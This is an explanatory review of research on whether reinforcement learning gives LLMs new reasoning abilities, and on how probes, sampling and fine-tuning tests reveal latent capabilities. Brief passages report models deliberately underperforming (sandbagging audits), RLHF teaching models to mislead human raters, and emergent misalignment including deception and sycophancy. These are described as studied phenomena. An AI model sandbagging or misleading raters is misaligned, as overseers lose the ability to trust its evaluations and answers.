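*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that training only improves reliability. It compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the math models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other groups had trained with GRPO or similar methods. The tests also included a Llama model, two coding models and a model that answers math questions about pictures.

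With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. (On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* found that the two were almost equal at 256 attempts.)

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points along the way.

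| Training steps | Training problems: 1 attempt | Training problems: 256 attempts | New problems: 1 attempt | New problems: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Current training appears to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. On MATH500, an easier test, the score with 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%.

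Most of the loss on new problems came after step 150, when one-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. By the end, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few problems.

The formula for ideal training predicts no narrowing. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the chance of a right answer cannot fall on any question. The loss must come from how real training departs from the formula, such as by using the same weights for every problem. An approach that works on most problems can then crowd out the unusual approach that one problem needs. Less varied sampling explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the original model's, it still solved fewer problems than the original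 model when both had many attempts.

### Whether the solutions were already there

The 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, had 30 problems. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of them when given many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

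Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the untrained model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. The average probability per token was about the same as for the untrained model's own more typical solutions. The researchers conclude that the reasoning was already in the untrained model.

But an average can hide a few important choices. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the untrained model assigns 40 of them a tenth of the probability that the trained model does, and the rest the same probability. Its perplexity, the usual measure of average surprise per token, is only about 10% higher, but the whole solution is 10⁴⁰ times less likely. The chance of solving the problem falls by much less, since many different solutions can be right.

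Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a few token choices make most of the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in one-attempt accuracy from training.

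Simply imitating the trained model's wording did much worse. Starting each of the untrained model's solutions with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting that word by a fixed rule lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned what to write at particular points, which is more than a change of style.

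With 256 attempts, the untrained model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the two combined 67.5%. The combination was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance. The trained model's own pass@k may therefore understate the value of what it learned, because its choices became better but less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the training created reasoning that the untrained model could not have produced.

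### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also overstate what the untrained model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and sound reasoning. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on about 17,000 math problems, using a separate 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The original model caught up as usual, given enough attempts, when only the answer counted, but when the reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which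 the original model can't have memorized because they appeared after its training data ended.

The difference was small on two easier math tests, and Minerva scores did not improve. A model acting as judge might also favor the trained model's writing style, although the researchers checked some of the judge's rejections by hand and agreed with them.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. This is some evidence against guessing, but six problems are too few to be conclusive.

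They also found crossing curves in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues tested two other coding models, and both generally stayed ahead of the starting model even with many attempts. Guessing can't explain why the two results differ, so the details of the training probably matter.

### Longer training on more varied tasks

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problems. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. On many tasks, the starting model failed however many attempts they sampled, while the trained model succeeded every time. Wen and colleagues point out that *ProRL* also acknowledges some losses in pass@k.

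If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ideal training could raise a 1% success rate to nearly 100%, so the starting model may already have been able to produce the right solutions, though with very low probability. But the results contradict the broader claim that trained models can solve only what their starting models solve in a realistic number of attempts.

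Short training runs often provide much less evidence about problems the original model can't solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified 29 grade-school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before a short run and right afterward. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. These problems were already well within its range, so they can't show what training does for harder ones.

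In another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the early gains came mostly from formatting. The reward required the model to put its answer inside special markers. After short training, the share of answers that were both right and correctly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The test seems to have had about 120 problems, so the model gained about 13, which is modest evidence that longer training adds some skill.

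### A little teaching at the edge of a model's ability

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small number of worked solutions to get past this obstacle. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample the model 256 times on each training problem to find those it solves rarely or never.
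2. Choose 20 to 43 of these problems, have a stronger model write detailed solutions, and train on them.
3. Use ordinary GRPO on a larger set of problems to make the new methods reliable.

The researchers ran this cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On three math tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. Another 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

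These gains may overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. Before training, one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2% of the MATH500 problems on the first attempt. That is less than half the share Qwen2.5-7B solved in the tests by Yue and colleagues, even though Wen and colleagues relied on the DeepSeek model to judge other models' reasoning. Its solutions may have exceeded the test's length limit or been in the wrong format, and training could have fixed that without improving its reasoning.

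The comparison also didn't include models trained only on the worked solutions, so it can't show how much the rewards contributed. Worked solutions can help a great deal by themselves. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Such training normally uses many solutions, whereas Cai and colleagues used a few dozen per round.

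### New skills from known steps

Reward can also make a problem solvable without a teacher, by improving the model's performance on the steps the problem requires. Suppose a model performs each step of a calculation correctly 30% of the time. It solves 9% of two-step problems, which is often enough for it to learn from the reward, but it solves an eight-step problem only about once in 15,000 attempts. If practice on short problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve 43% of eight-step problems (0.9⁸). A thousand attempts by the original model at an eight-step problem would probably all have failed, even though it could sometimes perform each step.

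Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models gain new skills by combining old ones. Their tasks used simple operations on strings of text. According to a summary of the paper, the advantage from training, measured by pass@k, shrank on easy problems but grew on difficult ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 basic operations and also found that reinforcement learning helped with unseen combinations.

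Nobody can be sure that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the web. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by using a small model trained only on rules for rewriting symbols. After further training that rewarded correct final answers, the model solved new problems that the starting model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

In other experiments, reinforcement learning helped only when models had already practised combining steps. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with renamed numbers, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included two-part problems. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, although it could solve the individual parts.

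The same researchers found no sign that training with reward could teach a model a new method. Some problems were easiest to solve by working forward and others by working backward from the result. On harder problems, reward training raised the scores of models that had learned only the forward method from 57.0% to 58.3%. Models that had learned both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly by learning which one to use.

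*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports that the model needed preparation before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string operations. Supervised training on combinations of operations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

Practicing each skill separately is often not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual math skills after training but struggled to combine them, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that models learned to combine skills by training on tasks that required both. This practice can carry over to other combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park,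 Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, could solve puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures absent from training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Both make sense if a model needs occasional successes to learn from. A model that sometimes links two steps correctly can get rewards and improve, while one that starts on three-part problems without practice may never get any.

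### Disagreements about facts and about the word "new"

More experiments could settle several of these disagreements by testing how the range of solvable problems changes with the length of training and the variety of tasks, and how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning. The results of Yue and colleagues conflict less with those of *ProRL* than the titles suggest, because Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually put a trained model ahead of the original however many attempts each gets.

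Other disagreements are about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in the strictest sense no solution it learns to write is new. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, and they treat 128 to 1,024 attempts as a realistic limit. By that standard, the eight-step solutions in the example are new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would call them an improvement of an existing strategy, and Yuan and colleagues would call them a new skill. Both groups could agree on every measurement, so no experiment can decide between these descriptions.

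A developer can judge whether feedback will help by estimating how often the model will earn a reward during training, either on the problem itself or on easier problems that share its steps.

### Human preferences instead of answer keys

All of these studies rewarded correct answers. Training on human preferences has the same shortage of correct solutions, because a rater can't choose one that the model never writes. But raters can sometimes provide information that an answer key doesn't. If two solutions both end in a wrong answer, a correctness reward gives them the same score, while an expert might prefer the one that starts with the right idea. Such preferences could help a model make progress on problems that it never fully solves.

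The benefits of long training are less likely to carry over when the reward is human approval, because a longer run gives the model more opportunity to exploit the raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes this problem.

### Small open models and the frontier

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Yue and colleagues called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the key to the success of much stronger reasoning models, which had won medals in international mathematics and programming contests. By late 2026, frontier models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

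Nobody had published solutions to those problems, so the models can't have copied the answers from their training data. The solutions may still be new combinations of known steps. It is also hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed, because frontier models benefit from more pretraining and can use tools and make many attempts. Outside researchers can't repeat the pass@k comparison on frontier models without access to the versions from before reinforcement learning. But a limit found in a 7-billion-parameter model after 450 training steps is weak evidence about what far larger training runs can achieve.

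## How far the diagnostic tests can be trusted

Predicting whether feedback can fix a failure requires a test of what the model can already do. Any such test can indicate an ability the model lacks (a false positive) or miss one it has (a false negative), and with ordinary models, researchers rarely know when either has happened. The cleanest check is to try the test on models that are known to have an ability but don't show it by default.

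### Models with a known ability

Greenblatt and Roger tested methods for recovering ability in models of about 7 billion parameters. The models could write code, solve math problems, explain bugs and answer multiple-choice questions, but by default they performed about as badly as a much weaker model. Because the researchers knew how well each model could do, they could measure how much of its ability each method recovered.

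Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples usually recovered most of the missing performance, and sometimes one example was enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Poor examples were not enough, however many were used. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older model, did better than it did but often far worse than they could have.

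Rewarding correct answers also recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining bugs, as did repeated rounds of DPO on the models' own answers. Both methods depended on the models making some reasonable attempts that could be rewarded. In math, the models' default attempts were so bad that training recovered much less, even though the models had the ability. A model's failure to improve under reinforcement learning is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

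These results are probably too optimistic about ordinary models. In most cases the researchers had first trained the models to do the tasks well, and a skill that a model picked up incidentally from web text may be harder to bring out.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods on models of this kind. Fine-tuning worked best and prompts with solved examples worked fairly well, but steering the models' internal states was ineffective. A researcher who relied on steering alone would have concluded that the models lacked abilities they had.

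### Five tests and their errors

| Test | False positive | False negative | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | The new prompt supplies the missing knowledge | Nobody finds the prompt that works | A prompt of similar length with no useful information |
| Repeated sampling | One of many guesses is right by luck | The right answer is too rare to appear | The same samples, graded against the answer to another question |
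| Choosing the better of two answers | The model picks the right one by luck or because of its length | The model favors its own answer | Swapped order, and pairs in which both answers fail |
| Probe | The probe learns the task itself or relies on a surface cue | The information is in a form or place the probe can't read | Random labels, and a classifier that sees only the text |
| Light fine-tuning | The training teaches the skill | The examples are poor, or no attempt earns a reward | Random labels, bad answers, or examples from an unrelated subject |

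Greenblatt and Roger use the translation of single French words to illustrate the problem with prompts. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator may bring out French it already knows. Putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt gives it the words' meanings. Solved examples fall in between, since they mostly show what the task is but may also teach the model a little about how to do it.

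Repeated sampling can make lucky guesses look like ability, for example on AIME problems, where every answer is a whole number. Grading the samples against the answer to a different question of the same type gives a rough estimate of how often guesses succeed. If a model's attempts at one AIME problem contain the answer to another just as often as the correct answer, they provide no evidence that it can solve either. Repeated sampling can also miss something a model knows, and this error is harder to rule out, as with the bus that Gemma 2 9B never attributed to Volvo Buses in 1,000 attempts.

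### Recognizing a better reply

As with facts, a model may recognize a good reply that it fails to produce. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with simulated conversations in which a user is in a mental health crisis. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and specified what a good reply should do, such as direct the person to a suitable source of help. They weighted each criterion by importance.

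The researchers paired model replies that failed a criterion with clinicians' replies that met it. For each pair, they asked the model that wrote the failed reply which one was better to send, without revealing the criterion or who wrote each reply. Then they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. The table covers 21 models and gives each outcome's share of the total weight of the failed criteria.

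| Outcome | Share of weight |
|---|---|
| Preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own reply lacked | 7.1% |
| Preferred the clinician's reply without naming what was missing | 3.9% |
| Identified the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it | 85.0% |
| Could not identify the reply that met the criterion | 4.1% |

A model that can't tell two replies apart will still choose correctly half the time if it guesses, so the true share in the last row could be about 8%, which is still small.

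The 85.0% is harder to interpret. Once a model knows that it should look for a source of help, it can find the reply that contains one mostly by reading. This doesn't show that the model could tell beforehand that the user needed one, which the Codex paper's definition of misalignment requires. On criteria about sources of help, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly endorsed leaving them out. Preference training seems well suited to correcting this kind of disagreement, provided that the raters apply the clinicians' standards.

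Models were also biased toward their own replies. When the two replies were within 20% of each other in length, models preferred their own, which failed the criterion, 92.8% of the time. Part of this may be a bias against clinicians' writing style. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's successful one, models preferred the alternative in 34.0% of cases, up from 10.4%. The researchers therefore treat 85.0% as an upper bound.

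Two of the paper's controls show why such checks are necessary. Llama 4 Maverick often failed to distinguish a clinician's reply from a deliberately weak one, so the table omits it. When neither reply in a pair met the criterion, three models never chose the alternative to their own reply and one always did. Raw preference rates from such models are weak evidence of the quality of the replies.

A model that recognizes what its reply is missing also can't necessarily supply it. In 300 conversations where a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked, the researchers gave the model back its explanation and asked for a new reply. The new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time, even though these conversations were the ones where the model had shown the most understanding.

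### A model that always says yes

Recognition tests can also miss information that a model has. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from a set of premises. The model answered "YES" every time, even when the researchers reversed the order of the two options.

The model's output scores were more informative than its answers. It always scored "YES" higher than "NO", but the difference tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger difference 89% of the time. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by reducing the model's bias toward "YES". A model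 with this problem needs only a small correction, which feedback could plausibly provide.

A probe on the model's internal states ranked 96% of such pairs correctly, only 7 or 8 points more than the output scores did. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage was less than 1 point. Someone who compared the probe only with the model's answers would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge was hidden.

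### Controls for probes

A probe can also do well because it learned the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, each word gets an arbitrary label instead, which it keeps everywhere it appears. The language model has no reason to encode these labels, so the second probe has to memorize them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

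selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the random ones may be good at memorizing. But such a small gap, called low selectivity, can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so selectivity depends partly on how much the model's internal states help the probe tell words apart.

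A simpler control shuffles the correct labels among the training examples. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correct medical answers scored between 0.71 and 0.77 with the correct labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Shuffling can expose a faulty procedure, but it can't show whether the probe relies on a surface cue, because it also breaks the link between cues and labels.

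*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how large this blind spot can be. A probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed, compared with 10.6% after shuffling. A classifier that used only the words in the description, with no access to the model, reached 54.6%, so only the remaining 9 points are evidence that the model had encoded more than the choice of words.

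Surface cues are a particular problem for probes that judge whether a model's answers are correct. Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did on new kinds of data. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that shared no facts with the test, so it couldn't have learned the test answers, but it could still have learned how correct answers look.

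Researchers can also design tests in which the obvious cue is misleading or useless. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deceptively worded requests to test whether probes could detect which abilities a request called for. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control.

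A model may still hold information that a probe fails to find. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result shows only that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state, could not read the property where researchers looked. Veikherman and colleagues' lower bounds for visual details allow for some probe errors, but most studies report no such bounds.

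Agreement between several tests is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a single test is. Villuri and colleagues asked a model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. They chose the wrong positions so that the coordinates alone didn't reveal which answer was correct. On long paths, both the output scores (0.54) and the probe (0.58) were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70, so it could detect partial knowledge.

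### Fine-tuning that teaches

Fine-tuning recovered the most ability in the experiments with known abilities, but it is also the test most likely to create the ability it is supposed to detect. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised training and reinforcement learning can each either reveal an ability or create one, so the choice of method doesn't show which happened.

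A model's score before training also isn't enough to predict how much training will improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

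In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training deliberately underperforming models on one correct example restored their full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a gain didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Training a model on one subject and testing it on another helps show whether it already had the knowledge being tested. When Greenblatt and Roger trained models on multiple-choice questions from one group of subjects, the models usually recovered much of their accuracy in other subjects. Training on biology answers can't give a model knowledge of history, so that knowledge must already have been there. This control is less decisive for skills, because a model trained on one kind of math problem may learn a method that works on another.

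Training on bad answers tests whether the content of the examples matters. Greenblatt and Roger found that examples from the weak model slightly raised accuracy on two of their four tasks, though much less than good examples did. A small gain after fine-tuning therefore need not come from anything correct in the examples.

Random labels can also serve as a control for fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues show that their measure of how much a model learns should be close to zero when the labels are random, however long the training lasts. They warn that a model often learns the required answer format first, which can look like a sudden gain in ability, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

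Another approach is to limit how much training can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 110 of the birth dates in the earlier example, so a large improvement across thousands of questions must come mostly from what the model already had. *Bits That Count*, which applied the measure by Donoway and colleagues to real models, found that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level.

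The random-reward results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* limit trust in these tests even more. In one experiment, the researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a math problem. Across 32 runs, the best final accuracy on real problems was 68.5%, up from 20.5% before training. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model therefore needed some hint of the task to improve, but not correct answers.

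Choosing the best of 32 runs uses the correct answers, because someone has to grade the runs, but the choice supplies at most five bits of information, far too little to teach arithmetic. The more serious weakness is false negatives, where a model fails this test but would still benefit from real feedback. Late in pretraining, OLMo-2 improved when researchers rewarded correct answers but hardly at all when they gave random rewards.

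### Ability lost during training

Training can also remove an ability, and the result may look like misalignment. This is a particular concern in research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to behave badly on unrelated prompts. If such a model starts giving false answers, it may now tend to mislead people, or it may just have become worse at answering.

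In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark called EMERGE that measures the two separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and false statements. For each behavior, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

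A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The researchers also tested science knowledge, math and instruction following. If the average of these three scores fell by more than 5 percentage points while bad behavior increased, they flagged lost ability as a possible cause.

| Model | Average shift toward bad behavior | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 points |
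| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 points |

Only Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B crossed the 5-point threshold. Ministral had the largest shift of all eight models, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability. But the two Gemma models had almost the same shift even though one lost ability and the other gained some, so lost ability is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

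For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning on these prompts was not enough by itself to cause the bad behavior. This control can't rule out every loss of knowledge, because bad answers may damage what a model knows in a way that good answers don't.

The share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, including by 23 percentage points for Ministral and 26.5 for Qwen3-8B. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers when it measures behavior, which keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment. But the remaining answers may come disproportionately from prompts that the damaged model still handles well.

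The 5-point rule can also miss losses. If a model's math score fell by 12 points and its other two scores rose by 3 points each, the average would fall by only 2 points. The three tests also don't cover most individual facts, such as the locations of real cities, which models forgot when Kaplan and colleagues taught them about invented cities.
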